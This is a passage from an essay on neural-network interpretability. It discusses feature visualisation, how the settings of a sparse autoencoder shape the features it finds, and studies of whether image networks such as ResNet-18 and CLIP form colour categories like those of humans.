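More recent work gives reason to treat some of these percentages with caution. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice between two photographs with two networks from a later study, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking. These carry little or no information about the unit, yet people were right 60.0 per cent of the time for one network and 53.6 per cent for the other. Colin and colleagues' explanation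 is that participants could still reject the photograph that resembled the weak examples. Such elimination may also have raised the scores in the experiment with ten people. It can't explain the whole advantage of photographs over synthetic pictures, because when Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strong example and no weak ones, accuracy was 73 per cent with a photograph and about 64 per cent with a synthetic picture.

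Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in each. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. Everyone saw both kinds of picture, so the study doesn't compare them. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. Of the six networks tested, they were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which was trained without labels, but those features ranked last both for how well people located them and for how far people's descriptions agreed.

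Researchers also continue to improve the pictures. A method called MACO, for example, constrains how strongly fine and coarse patterns appear in the picture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test of MACO modelled on the hidden-square task. Among 174 participants, accuracy differed significantly depending on the kind of visualisation they saw. However, the units came from the output layer, so the result is only weak evidence about a colour unit in the middle of a network.

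*VITAL* (2025) tests a new method with 58 people, who matched its pictures to words, compared them with photographs that strongly activate the unit, and described them in their own words. The pictures did better than those of earlier methods. But the comparison with photographs measures whether a picture looks like the unit's top examples. If a unit responds to red but its top examples all show fire engines, a picture of a fire engine would score well.

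### What a vivid red picture is evidence for

The best defence of feature visualisation is that it suggests hypotheses for other methods to test. Olah and colleagues' first picture for one unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. They then optimised several pictures at once, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like a dog's fur.

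Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. Exploration is useful because a synthetic picture may suggest a content for the unit that nobody had thought to test. This use is defensible only if someone then tests the suggestion. For a colour unit, one such test would be to change the colour of a photograph while keeping its shapes the same.

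If the red unit's picture is a vivid red field with no recognisable object in it, it shows that reddish pixels can activate the unit strongly without the outline of a fire engine or a strawberry. This fact about the network doesn't depend on any analyst. It makes *typically red object* less plausible as the unit's content, but doesn't rule it out. The unit's response to the red field might be an error, as the frog's response to a pellet is on Millikan's theory.

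A red picture also doesn't show that the unit responds only to red. A single search finds only one peak in the unit's response. For a unit like the one in CLIP that responds both to yellow and to the written word "yellow", the search might produce a patch of colour and no letters. Borowski and colleagues mention a related worry, that pictures of the maximum may miss features that produce, say, 70 per cent of it. If the fruit sorter's unit responds most strongly to crimson, the picture will be crimson and won't show the analyst at which shade of orange the response stops.

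The method also produces a picture for whatever the analyst chooses to maximise, whether or not it functions as a single feature in the network. Olah and colleagues visualised one unit and got cats, foxes and cars. They also found that random directions in activation space often gave pictures that seemed interpretable, though less often than single units did. An analyst could therefore get a convincing red picture from a direction that has no particular role in the network.

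## How the choice of method changes which features are found

To look for the features a network actually uses, and not just any direction that yields a convincing picture, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder. It finds directions in the network's activations without a list of properties to look for, such as red or curved. The results still depend on the analyst, who chooses the autoencoder's settings, because different settings produce different features from the same network.

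### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes a point *x* in activation space and computes an activation for each latent, usually as a weighted sum with negative results turned into zero. The decoder has a direction *d* for each latent and rebuilds the point from the latents' activations *f*:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the weights, directions and offset to lower a loss with two parts:

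‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original point and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' total activation. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every point from a mixture of hundreds of latents, and nobody could say what any one of them was for. The technique predates its use on language models, and Barez and colleagues trace it to work on sparse coding in the 1990s.

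The analyst chooses the layer, the data, the number of latents, the length of training and the value of λ. In a common variant called TopK, the analyst drops the penalty and sets the number of latents that may be active at once. A random seed, which determines the starting weights, also affects the result.

### Dividing the hue circle

Suppose a layer encodes hue as a point on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. An analyst trains a sparse autoencoder with four latents, only one of which can be active at a time, and their directions end up at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Yellow activates the latent at 90, a yellow-green. A second analyst uses eight latents, spaced 45 degrees apart, and yellow activates the one at 45, an orange-yellow.

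| Hue | Active latent out of four | Active latent out of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red (0) | 0, red | 0, red |
| Orange (30) | 0, red | 45, orange-yellow |
| Yellow (60) | 90, yellow-green | 45, orange-yellow |
| Green (120) | 90, yellow-green | 135, slightly bluish green |
| Blue (240) | 270, violet | 225, slightly greenish blue |

The network and its activations for every picture are unchanged, but the first analyst would report that the network groups orange with red and yellow with green, while the second would report that it groups orange with yellow.

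The larger dictionary is more accurate. When one latent is active, the squared error is the squared sine of the angle between the hue and the latent, so the error for yellow falls from 0.25 to 0.07. If all hues are equally common, the average error falls from 0.18 to 0.05. Sixteen latents would be even more accurate and would group the hues differently again, so greater accuracy doesn't make the second analyst's groups the right ones.

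The size of the penalty also affects the result. Suppose the first analyst keeps the four directions but lets any number of latents be active and uses the loss with λ. Yellow lies between the latents for red and yellow-green, and activations of 0.5 for red and 0.87 for yellow-green would reconstruct it exactly. If λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when these activations are 0.4 and 0.77, so yellow is represented as a mixture of red and yellow-green. If λ is 1, the loss is lowest when they are 0 and 0.37, so yellow is represented as a weak yellow-green. A trained encoder only approximates these values.

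### Three analyses of the same curves

Researchers have analysed the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 in three ways. A curve's orientation, like hue, can be any angle in a full circle, and an experimenter can draw a curve at any orientation.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) drew artificial curves and measured how the activations of ten single units in one layer changed with orientation and curvature. Each unit's activation peaked at one orientation and fell on either side, and as one unit's activation fell, another's rose. Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for ordinary images. Changes in colour and brightness had little effect on the activations.

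Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one of the units, without seeing its activations. Almost all the photographs that activated it strongly showed a curve near its preferred orientation. Weak activations are far more common, and many of the photographs that produced them showed no curve that he could see. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's average activation. Some of the remaining photographs contained faint curves that he had missed, but the figure still leaves doubt about what weak activations mean.

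Further evidence that these units detect curves comes from their weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how researchers worked out an algorithm from the weights and used it to build artificial curve units by hand. The artificial units' activations are close to those of the originals over a range of orientations and curvatures.

The ten units leave gaps at some orientations, where none of them responds strongly. This is partly because the layer also has "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the layer where curve detectors are concentrated, with eight latents for every unit. Some latents closely matched the known curve units, and others filled several of the gaps.

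One double curve unit split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty grew, the double latent's maximum activation fell and those of the two single latents rose. The network stayed the same, so how strongly this double curve feature shows up depends on the analysis. Gorton presents the work as a very early report of examples, not a systematic test.

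In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues looked for groups of directions, called blocks, instead of individual directions. Their starting loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active block. It doesn't penalize how the directions within a block combine, so a single block can hold a whole loop of related states, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder would have to divide among many latents.

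When Fel and colleagues showed InceptionV1 curves at every orientation, one block stayed active throughout, and its contribution to the layer's activations traced a closed loop. They broke this loop down into simpler motions. The motion that goes round once per full turn of the curve accounts for 59 per cent of the variance, the one that goes round twice for 18 per cent, and the one that goes round three times for 12 per cent. The motion that goes round twice returns to the same place when the curve is turned by 180 degrees, which they think explains why some curve-detecting units repeat their response after half a turn.

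### Whether the three analyses disagree

Fel and colleagues call the many separate latents for curves "an artifact of the featurizer", the method that extracts the features. They are right that the number of latents isn't a property of InceptionV1, because a larger dictionary can divide the same loop more finely. But their single block also depends on their method, because they looked for blocks and allowed each one sixteen dimensions. They describe the model behind this method as a hypothesis about activations.

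On artificial data built from known shapes, the method's blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of each shape's variance on average, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This is evidence that the method finds loops and surfaces when they exist, which makes it more likely that the curve loop is real. However, the artificial data was built to fit the hypothesis, so it can't show that a trained network fits it too.

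The three analyses mostly agree about the layer. In all of them, it responds to curves, and its response changes gradually with orientation. But anyone who looked only at the ten units might think that the network couldn't detect certain orientations, and Gorton's latents are evidence against that. The claim that the loop has a repeating pattern is also new, and other researchers could find it to be false. Whether the layer has ten curve features, several dozen or one, though, depends mainly on how one divides what all three analyses describe.

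Some divisions may still be better than others. Fel and colleagues compare them by the number of bits needed to describe the activations, a test much like Dennett's standard for real patterns. Suppose a dictionary has sixteen directions and four are active. There are 1,820 ways to choose four from sixteen, so it takes about 10.8 bits to say which four are active. If the directions form four blocks of four and one whole block is active, it takes only 2 bits to say which block.

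Fel and colleagues found that in DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. This shorter length is a reason to prefer blocks, and it doesn't depend on what an analyst finds easy to name. However, the description has to be accurate enough for some purpose, and Fel and colleagues set the required accuracy by how well DINOv3's activations still served tasks such as classification.

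### What changes with the seed and the size

Two runs with identical settings can produce different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on language models, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

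A threshold of 0.7 would be lenient on the hue circle, where it would count red and the orange-yellow at 45 degrees as the same feature. It is much stricter in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, only 30 per cent of 131,000 latents were shared, compared with 42 per cent of about 32,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents appeared in only one run.

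The unshared latents weren't all noise. One in the first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated this description highly. Its closest match in the second run, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. An analyst with only the second dictionary might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish those abbreviations.

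The overlap between two runs also depends on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. Autoencoders trained with the penalty were also more consistent than those with a fixed number of active latents. Earlier studies reported that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared, but they used a different model, smaller dictionaries and the penalty. The 30 per cent figure therefore applies to one model, one dictionary size and one design, and is not a general measure of how much of a network's structure is real.

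Dictionaries can have different latents and still describe the same structure in the network, as the hue circle shows. Suppose training with a new seed puts the four latents at 60, 150, 240 and 330 degrees. Yellow now has its own latent, while red activates the one at 330, a pinkish red. Both dictionaries still describe the same circle in the same plane. If all hues are equally common, the average error is again 0.18, so the loss does not distinguish them.

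Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of something similar in real networks. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. In a simplified model with known features, the autoencoders recovered the right low-dimensional region each time but divided it into different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that unstable latents reflect reproducible structure, so they aren't simply failures.

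The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary affects which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that can't be divided further. If they do, a large enough dictionary might reach the basic features that smaller ones blur together. When latents from larger dictionaries were moved into smaller ones, some only replaced a similar latent, but others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

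Leask and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. Latents in large dictionaries were often combinations of latents from smaller ones. For example, the direction of the orange-yellow latent at 45 degrees is 0.71 times the red direction plus 0.71 times the yellow-green one. The eight-latent dictionary makes finer distinctions, but the four-latent one needs fewer parts, so neither is more basic. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for other ways to find canonical features or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

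### A coffee feature and its label

Latents come without names, whichever dictionary an analyst chooses. A large dictionary has too many for people to label by hand, so a program usually prompts a language model to describe each latent from some of the texts that activate it. The program then tests how well the model can predict the latent's activation on other texts from that description.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines labels made in this way for Llama 3.1. One latent in a late layer was labeled "references to coffee", but it responded to the text "coff", so it was active for "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Given a prompt about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the model wrote about a coffin. With the latent suppressed, it used words such as "casket" instead.

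Here the label was wrong. The latent responded to a string of letters, and changing the latent affected how the network used that string, so its response to "coffin" was no reason to think that the network confuses coffins with coffee. Another latent, in a middle layer, was active for coffee in English, German and Japanese text, and fits the label "coffee" much better. A language model's latent labelled "red" could be mislabelled in the same way if it responded to the letters in "credit" or "hundred".

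Other cases in the study are less clear. For example, a latent labelled as responding to exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active for exposure in photography. The label may have been too narrow, or the autoencoder may have merged several features into one. An analyst has to know what counts as one feature to decide between these explanations, and can't learn that by improving the label.

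A label can predict a feature's activity well even if the network didn't learn that feature. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), sparse autoencoders find latents that seem interpretable even in language models with random weights, possibly because the text already has structure and some of it survives random processing. Similarly, an untrained image network might have directions that are more active for red pictures because red and green pixels have different values. On a theory that bases content on training, these directions would not yet be about red. Comparing a trained network with a random one helps show what training added.

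### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope for a canonical dictionary depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network computes entirely with directions that each represent one understandable property. If so, a large enough catalogue of these directions would describe the network completely. Paulo and Belrose point out that a plan to make AI safer by listing and checking all of a model's features seems to assume that the model divides into such features in only one way.

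Critics of the hypothesis generally accept that networks represent many properties as directions. They doubt that this holds for everything a network does, and that the world comes divided into simple properties. Red could be one property or a collection of scarlet, crimson and brick. Training an autoencoder with more latents doesn't settle which, because in the extreme case it could have a separate latent for every picture in its training data.

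The sparsity penalty can favour dictionaries whose latents stand for combinations of features. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes as six directions at right angles to each other, and a red triangle adds a length of 1 along two of them. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, needs a single activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the red triangle's representation exactly, so the second dictionary has the lower loss, even though it has no latent for red. An analyst who relied on it would miss the simpler way this network encodes colour.

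Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work on language models in which a latent for words beginning with L failed to activate on "lion" because a more specific latent responded to that word. A latent for red could likewise fail to activate on fire engines if the dictionary had a separate latent for them, even if the network had detected the red.

Another criticism is that a network can follow a rule without having a feature for it. The toy unit that learned to subtract the redness of a patch's surroundings discounts coloured light, but no part of it represents that rule, which comes from how its two weights work together. Knowing that a network has a feature for red also does not explain how the network tells red from orange. Even if everyone agreed on a complete list of a network's features, the list would not fully explain what the network does.

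### What the evidence can single out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis, which didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the social situations in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than chance findings, because several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well.

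On this account, an analyst makes three choices: which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure error. An explanation *e* then has an average error

*L*(*e*) = the average over questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer given by *e*)

where *D* is the chosen measure. The task is identifiable if only one of the allowed explanations has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the analyst has agreed to ignore. Otherwise, the analyst should report the whole set of equally good explanations instead of an arbitrary one.

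In the hue example, suppose the task is to predict each picture's point in activation space, with squared error as the measure. Suppose also that the allowed explanations are sets of four latents at right angles, with one active at a time. Rotating the whole set by any angle leaves the average error at 0.18, so the task isn't identifiable. If the allowed explanations are instead flat planes, only the plane that contains the circle has an error of zero. The same activations therefore determine the plane but not the four latents.

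A realist may object that a network runs one particular algorithm whether or not anyone can find it. The paper replies that its argument is compatible with this view, because a realist who wants to find the algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. The reply is fair, but it concerns what researchers can know, while the realist's claim was about what the network does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues state this limit in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, where they write that identifiability is about what evidence can recover, not what exists.

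Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look, weigh and feel the same, but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, the network might treat hues on either side of 20 degrees differently even though the reconstruction error doesn't show it. Changing the hue inside the network and recording the output could reveal this difference.

According to the paper, no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but finding the best one becomes an "objective inference problem" once the analyst has made the three choices. Similarly, someone can choose to ask for a town's population instead of its area, but can't choose what the population is. The number of colour latents may depend on the analyst's choices in this way, while the error of each dictionary is a fact about the network and the data.

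### Why several divisions need not make content arbitrary

The activations rule out most possible dictionaries, so a feature for red is not purely the analyst's invention. If all four latents lay between red and yellow-green, the nearest one to blue would be 120 degrees away and would stay inactive. The error for blue would then be 1, as large as if there were no latents. The analyst can choose among many good divisions, but how good a division is doesn't depend on the analyst's preference.

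The good divisions are also compatible. An active yellow-green latent in the dictionary of four means the hue lies between 45 and 135 degrees. An active orange-yellow latent in the dictionary of eight means it lies between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. Pure yellow, at 60 degrees, falls within both ranges. The two labels don't conflict because each names the middle of its range rather than the exact colour in the picture.

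The choice between four latents and eight also doesn't affect whether the layer represents the color of the paint or the color of the pixels. Suppose the white wall under the red lamp produces a point at 0 degrees, which both dictionaries classify as red. Whether that is an error depends on what training shaped the layer to register, however the circle is divided. A theory that bases content on causes or training can therefore apply to positions on the circle without referring to the latents.

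Another reason to apply it to positions is that the point on the circle is in the network itself, so the network's training could have shaped where that point falls for each picture. A latent's activation is a number in the sparse autoencoder, which the analyst trained after the network was finished. The latents' borders at 45 or 22.5 degrees came from that autoencoder, so the network's training could not have shaped them.

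This defence of content does not by itself justify the label "red". A position on a smooth circle can be about a particular hue without being about red, which in English covers a range of hues and ends somewhere before orange. If the network's response changes gradually with hue and shows nothing different at that border, the border comes from the analyst's language. If its later layers respond differently to a pair of hues on opposite sides of a border than to an equally spaced pair on the same side, the network has its own border, which an analyst can find without relying on any language's colour words.

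## Whether networks have colour categories of their own

An analyst can check whether a network has its own borders between hues by changing the test colours without changing the network. Psychologists have used this method with pigeons. They trained the birds to match colours to one of three samples, then showed them new colours and noted the hues at which the birds switched from one sample to another. When they repeated the experiment with different training colours, the birds switched at similar hues.

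*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to ResNet-18, an image network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object.

### Moving the training colours

De Vries and colleagues replaced the layer that outputs the object scores with a new one that had between four and nine outputs. Each output stood for a narrow band of hues, and the bands were evenly spaced around the hue circle. Each training picture showed the word "color", in a hue from one of the bands, on a grey background. Training changed only the new layer's weights, so the activations it received still came from the original training on objects.

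They then tested 100 hues from the whole circle, with 60 pictures of each, and recorded which band the network chose most often for each hue. A border lies wherever the chosen band changes from one hue to the next. They repeated this 150 times for each number of outputs, shifting the bands slightly each time, and trained 900 new layers in all.

If a network encodes hue evenly, the new layer should put each border about halfway between two bands, and the border should move when the bands do. Such a border would come from the analyst, like the borders between latents in a sparse autoencoder. If a border stays in place while the bands move, its position must come from the part of the network that didn't change.

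Suppose the new layer assigns each hue to the band that produces the most similar response. In one network, the response grows by one unit per degree of hue. In another, it grows at the same rate except between 45 and 55 degrees, where it grows five times as fast.

| Training bands (degrees) | Border in the even network | Border in the uneven network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 70 | 40 | 48 |
| 20 and 80 | 50 | 50 |
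| 30 and 90 | 60 | 52 |

When the bands move by 10 degrees, the border in the uneven network moves by only 2 degrees. Yet this network's response is continuous across all hues and only changes faster in one place. A stable border is therefore evidence that a network's response changes more for some differences in hue than for others of the same size, and a category in this sense can be a matter of degree.

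In ResNet-18, the borders gathered at about seven places. To measure how stable they were, de Vries and colleagues took pairs of runs and calculated how far they would have to shift one set of answers around the hue circle to best match the other. Stable borders need little shifting. The researchers compared the results with two simulations. In the categorical simulation, they trained a network from scratch on the seven categories they had found, and in the continuous one, they made the borders move exactly with the bands. The distribution of shifts for ResNet-18 overlapped by 74 per cent with the categorical simulation and by 48 per cent with the continuous one.

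The real data differed significantly from both simulations. De Vries and colleagues attribute the difference from the categorical simulation to noise, since a network that learns objects should represent colour categories less cleanly than one that learns them directly. That is plausible, but a network that encodes hue continuously and unevenly, like the one in the table, would also fall between the two simulations.

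The number seven is less certain than the existence of stable borders. De Vries and colleagues had no earlier work on which to base the number of outputs, so they pooled the results for four to nine outputs. With nine bands and seven categories, at least two bands must share a category, and the border between them must come from the training colours. The pooled counts show seven or eight breaks, and a peak-finding program picked out seven of them.

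### Searching for the borders from scratch

A second experiment used a different sign of a category, the speed of learning. A network should learn to give two hues the same answer more quickly if they belong to the same category than if a border separates them.

De Vries and colleagues began with 100 sets of seven borders in random positions. For each set, they trained a new output layer to treat the hues just inside one border and the hues just inside the next as a single class. They trained each layer for three passes through the training pictures, then ranked the sets by how well the layers had learned. They kept the ten best sets for the next round, and a program combined borders from the better sets to make 90 new sets. They ran 40 rounds and repeated the whole search 12 times.

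The searches settled close to the borders from the first experiment, except for the one between green and turquoise, which had also lacked a sharp peak in that experiment. The agreement on the other borders is good evidence of where they lie, because the searches started from random positions and used a different measure. It doesn't confirm the number of borders, because de Vries and colleagues set that at seven in advance.

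They also tried more complicated pictures. In one test, the network had to classify three words of the same colour while ignoring two words in random colours and a coloured background. It made the fewest errors when the training colours came from the middle of a category and more when they came from near a border. In another test, a new output layer learned to recognise 14 kinds of hand-drawn object, such as strawberries and school buses. Each kind was filled with colours from its own narrow band, and each colour category contained two bands. The layer usually still recognised an object when its colour changed within the category, but did much worse when the colour crossed a border. It apparently relied on shape to distinguish two objects whose colours shared a category.

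De Vries and colleagues took the hues for all these tests from HSV, a rearrangement of red, green and blue pixel values into hue, saturation and brightness, and kept saturation and brightness at their maximum. These hues include the strong colours typical of human categories and stay close to the pixel values the network was trained on. But they vary in lightness, with full yellow much lighter than full blue. When the researchers added variations in brightness to the pictures, the borders were similar but not identical. A hue circle in a single plane of RGB space also produced categories, though noisier ones. The exact positions of the borders therefore depend somewhat on the stimuli, even in the same network.

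### Ten people on the same line of hues

To compare the network with people, de Vries and colleagues asked ten observers, including two of the study's authors, to do a similar task on an iPad. A coloured ring appeared in the centre, and the observer tapped whichever of seven surrounding disks looked most similar. Each observer completed 1,225 trials, which combined 35 central hues with 35 shifts of the disks.

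The observers' borders also tended to stay in place. Their categories, like the network's, were narrow between red and yellow and widest in green. A statistical test showed that the observers' borders agreed with one another more than chance would explain. The test didn't compare the observers with the network, so the evidence that those two agree is the resemblance between their patterns.

The choice of hues may also explain part of this resemblance. Equal steps along the HSV line don't look equally large to people. If a long stretch of the line is greens that look much alike, green will be a wide category for anyone who judges colours from it. A network that encodes differences between colours roughly as people do could then have a wide green too, whether or not it has human categories.

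A good match with these observers also doesn't mean that the network's categories match English colour words. English has six basic terms for the hues on this line, whereas the network had about seven categories, including turquoise. The network never learned any colour names, so its category borders can't be direct copies of colour words.

### Depending on the task and depending on the analyst

De Vries and colleagues also changed how they trained networks. In one case, they kept the same images and architecture but trained the network to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. They added several more controls after reviewers asked whether the categories would appear in other networks.

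| Network | Borders |
| --- | --- |
| Other architectures trained on objects | Similar to those in ResNet-18 |
| Same images, trained on natural and man-made scenes | Some stayed in place, but they didn't divide the hue circle as people do |
| Trained on objects, with a random hue shift for every image | No clear borders |
| Random weights and no training | Jumped about considerably, with a slight tendency to stay in place |

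These comparisons show that the borders depend on training, which doesn't mean that they depend on the analyst. A different task would have given ResNet-18 different borders, but after training, most of its borders stayed in roughly the same place when the analysts moved their bands.

This is also what one would expect if content depends on training. The fruit sorter may need a border where fruit becomes ripe, while a network that sorts scenes doesn't need one there. The border would then be observer-independent but not universal, and it would be a mistake to speak of the colour categories of neural networks in general.

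The task influences the network's categories, but some borders may also reflect which colours are common in photographs. When de Vries and colleagues clustered the pixels of the training images by colour alone, the clusters partly matched the network's categories. The result for random weights suggests that the architecture may also contribute a little.

A stable border still doesn't show whether a feature is about reddish pixels or red paint, because these pictures had no shadows or coloured lamps, and neither did those that Arias and colleagues showed CLIP.

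### Eight colours chosen in advance

*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) uses a different test, which starts from human categories. Akbarinia trains a simple classifier on a network's activations to find the odd one out among four pictures of a shape, one of which has a different colour. The classifier then receives four pictures with no correct answer. Two show the colour under test, one a typical red and one a typical orange. If the classifier picks the orange picture as the odd one out, the test colour counts as closer to red.

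Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight typical colours (pink, red, orange, brown, yellow, green, blue and purple) and assigned each test colour, a Munsell chip, to one of the eight. The score was the percentage of 209 chips for which the network's category matched the name people had given.

Object-recognition networks matched up to 76 per cent of the chips, the image part of CLIP up to 89 per cent, and CLIP choosing between colour names up to 95 per cent. A simple rule that assigns each chip to the typical colour with the nearest pixel values matched 68 per cent, which makes the networks' scores less impressive. Akbarinia points out that when only confident answers counted, the rule's score dropped to a third while the networks' scores changed little. This suggests that the networks add something to the pixel values, which the unadjusted scores alone wouldn't show.

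The test also can't reveal a category that people don't have. If the fruit sorter had a single category from deep orange to crimson, the test would still divide those hues between orange and red. A high score therefore shows that a network matches people on eight colours, but stable borders are stronger evidence that it has categories of its own.

Akbarinia attributes CLIP's advantage to language. That may be right, but CLIP also learned from more than 200 times as many images as the object-recognition networks, and the number and variety of those images could explain some of the difference. Gokan and Shapiro (2026) give language a more limited role. In *Alignment and Refinement*, a conference abstract on 21 networks, they found that language strengthened minor distinctions already present in networks trained only on images and added no new ones.

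Akbarinia compared 24 networks with the same architecture and training images to study the effect of the training task. Their best scores ranged from 16 to 82 per cent. Networks trained on tasks involving two-dimensional image properties, such as removing noise or finding edges, did worst. Those trained to recover three-dimensional properties such as depth did moderately well, and those trained to classify or segment what the images showed did best.

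One of the tasks with human-like results was scene classification, which seems to contradict what de Vries and colleagues found. Akbarinia concludes that object recognition is not uniquely connected to colour categories. But the scene network in the earlier study only had to separate natural scenes from man-made ones, and it was trained on different images. The two studies differ on which tasks lead to human-like categories, but both found that the task matters.

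The studies also disagree about where in a network the categories appear. De Vries and colleagues report that the first layer of ResNet-18 strongly reflects them. Akbarinia found no categorical effect in the first layer of any network, and found the closest match with human categories in the middle layers. Gokan and Shapiro found categories in the first layer, but centred on cyan, magenta and yellow. These findings may conflict less than they seem, because a layer with borders in unusual places would score badly on a test that only counts matches with human colour names.

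Another difficulty is that Akbarinia's test ends by turning graded results into single categories. Suppose a chip counts as red in 51 per cent of comparisons and as orange in 49 per cent in one network, and the reverse in another. The test puts the chip in a different category for each network, although the networks respond to it almost identically. Before this step, the results for different layers of the CLIP and object-recognition networks had an average rank correlation of 0.63. After it, the layers agreed on the category of 54 per cent of the chips. Akbarinia concludes that the underlying representations are more alike than the categories. A correlation and a percentage aren't directly comparable, so the two figures don't establish this. But the example shows that the test can produce part of a disagreement about categories.

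### Which two colours are more alike

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. They tested a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the same collection of photographs used to train ResNet-18. In an online survey, 100 people saw two pairs of colours at a time and chose the more similar pair. For each network, the researchers measured how similar the activations were for the two colours in each pair, then checked whether the pair with the more similar activations was the one most people had chosen.

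Over 200 such comparisons, the ResNet agreed with the majority 56.5 per cent of the time and a vision transformer 46.5 per cent, neither significantly different from guessing. A network trained to transfer the style of one picture to another agreed 66 per cent of the time. A much simpler algorithm based on wavelets, which are filters that measure patterns at different scales, reached 71 per cent, and distance in a colour space designed to match human vision reached 73 per cent.

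The ResNet's figure depends heavily on which colours were in the survey. Nadler and colleagues picked 140 of the 200 colour pairs because the ResNet and the wavelet algorithm strongly disagreed about them, and the other 60 because the two agreed. The ResNet matched the majority in 71.1 per cent of comparisons that included at least one of those 60 pairs, but in only 40.6 per cent of the rest. The overall figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the ResNet would agree with people about randomly chosen colours.

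The ResNet still differed from people on some comparisons. For instance, it treated light brown and purple as more alike than light green and light yellow, whereas people consistently judged the opposite. Such a network could nevertheless have its category borders in the same places as people do. The colours in each pair belong to different categories, so the borders alone don't determine which pair is closer.

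The methods also differ in how they use the activations. Suppose colours affect a layer along ten directions, and only two separate hues as people do. The new output layers that de Vries and colleagues trained could give most weight to those two, while the similarity score that Nadler and colleagues used counts all ten. The first method could then find human-like borders where the second finds similarities unlike those people report, and both would be correct. Neither method shows which of the ten directions the original network uses to recognise objects.

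### Categories with gradual borders

People's colour categories don't have sharp edges. A colour can be mostly red and slightly orange, and a test that gives it only one name misses the orange. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) therefore compares eleven image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) with COLIBRI, a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI has 86 overlapping categories and gives every colour a degree of membership in each.

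Igali and Shamoi first tested the encoders on categories alone. They labelled each of the 330 chips from the World Color Survey with its strongest COLIBRI category, grouped the chips by the encoders' outputs, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the encoders scored between 0.27 and 0.36, with overlapping margins of error. The encoders also didn't differ clearly on a measure of how compact the categories were. This test may be too coarse to find differences, because only 50 of the 86 categories are the strongest for any chip, and Igali and Shamoi left out those with fewer than four chips.

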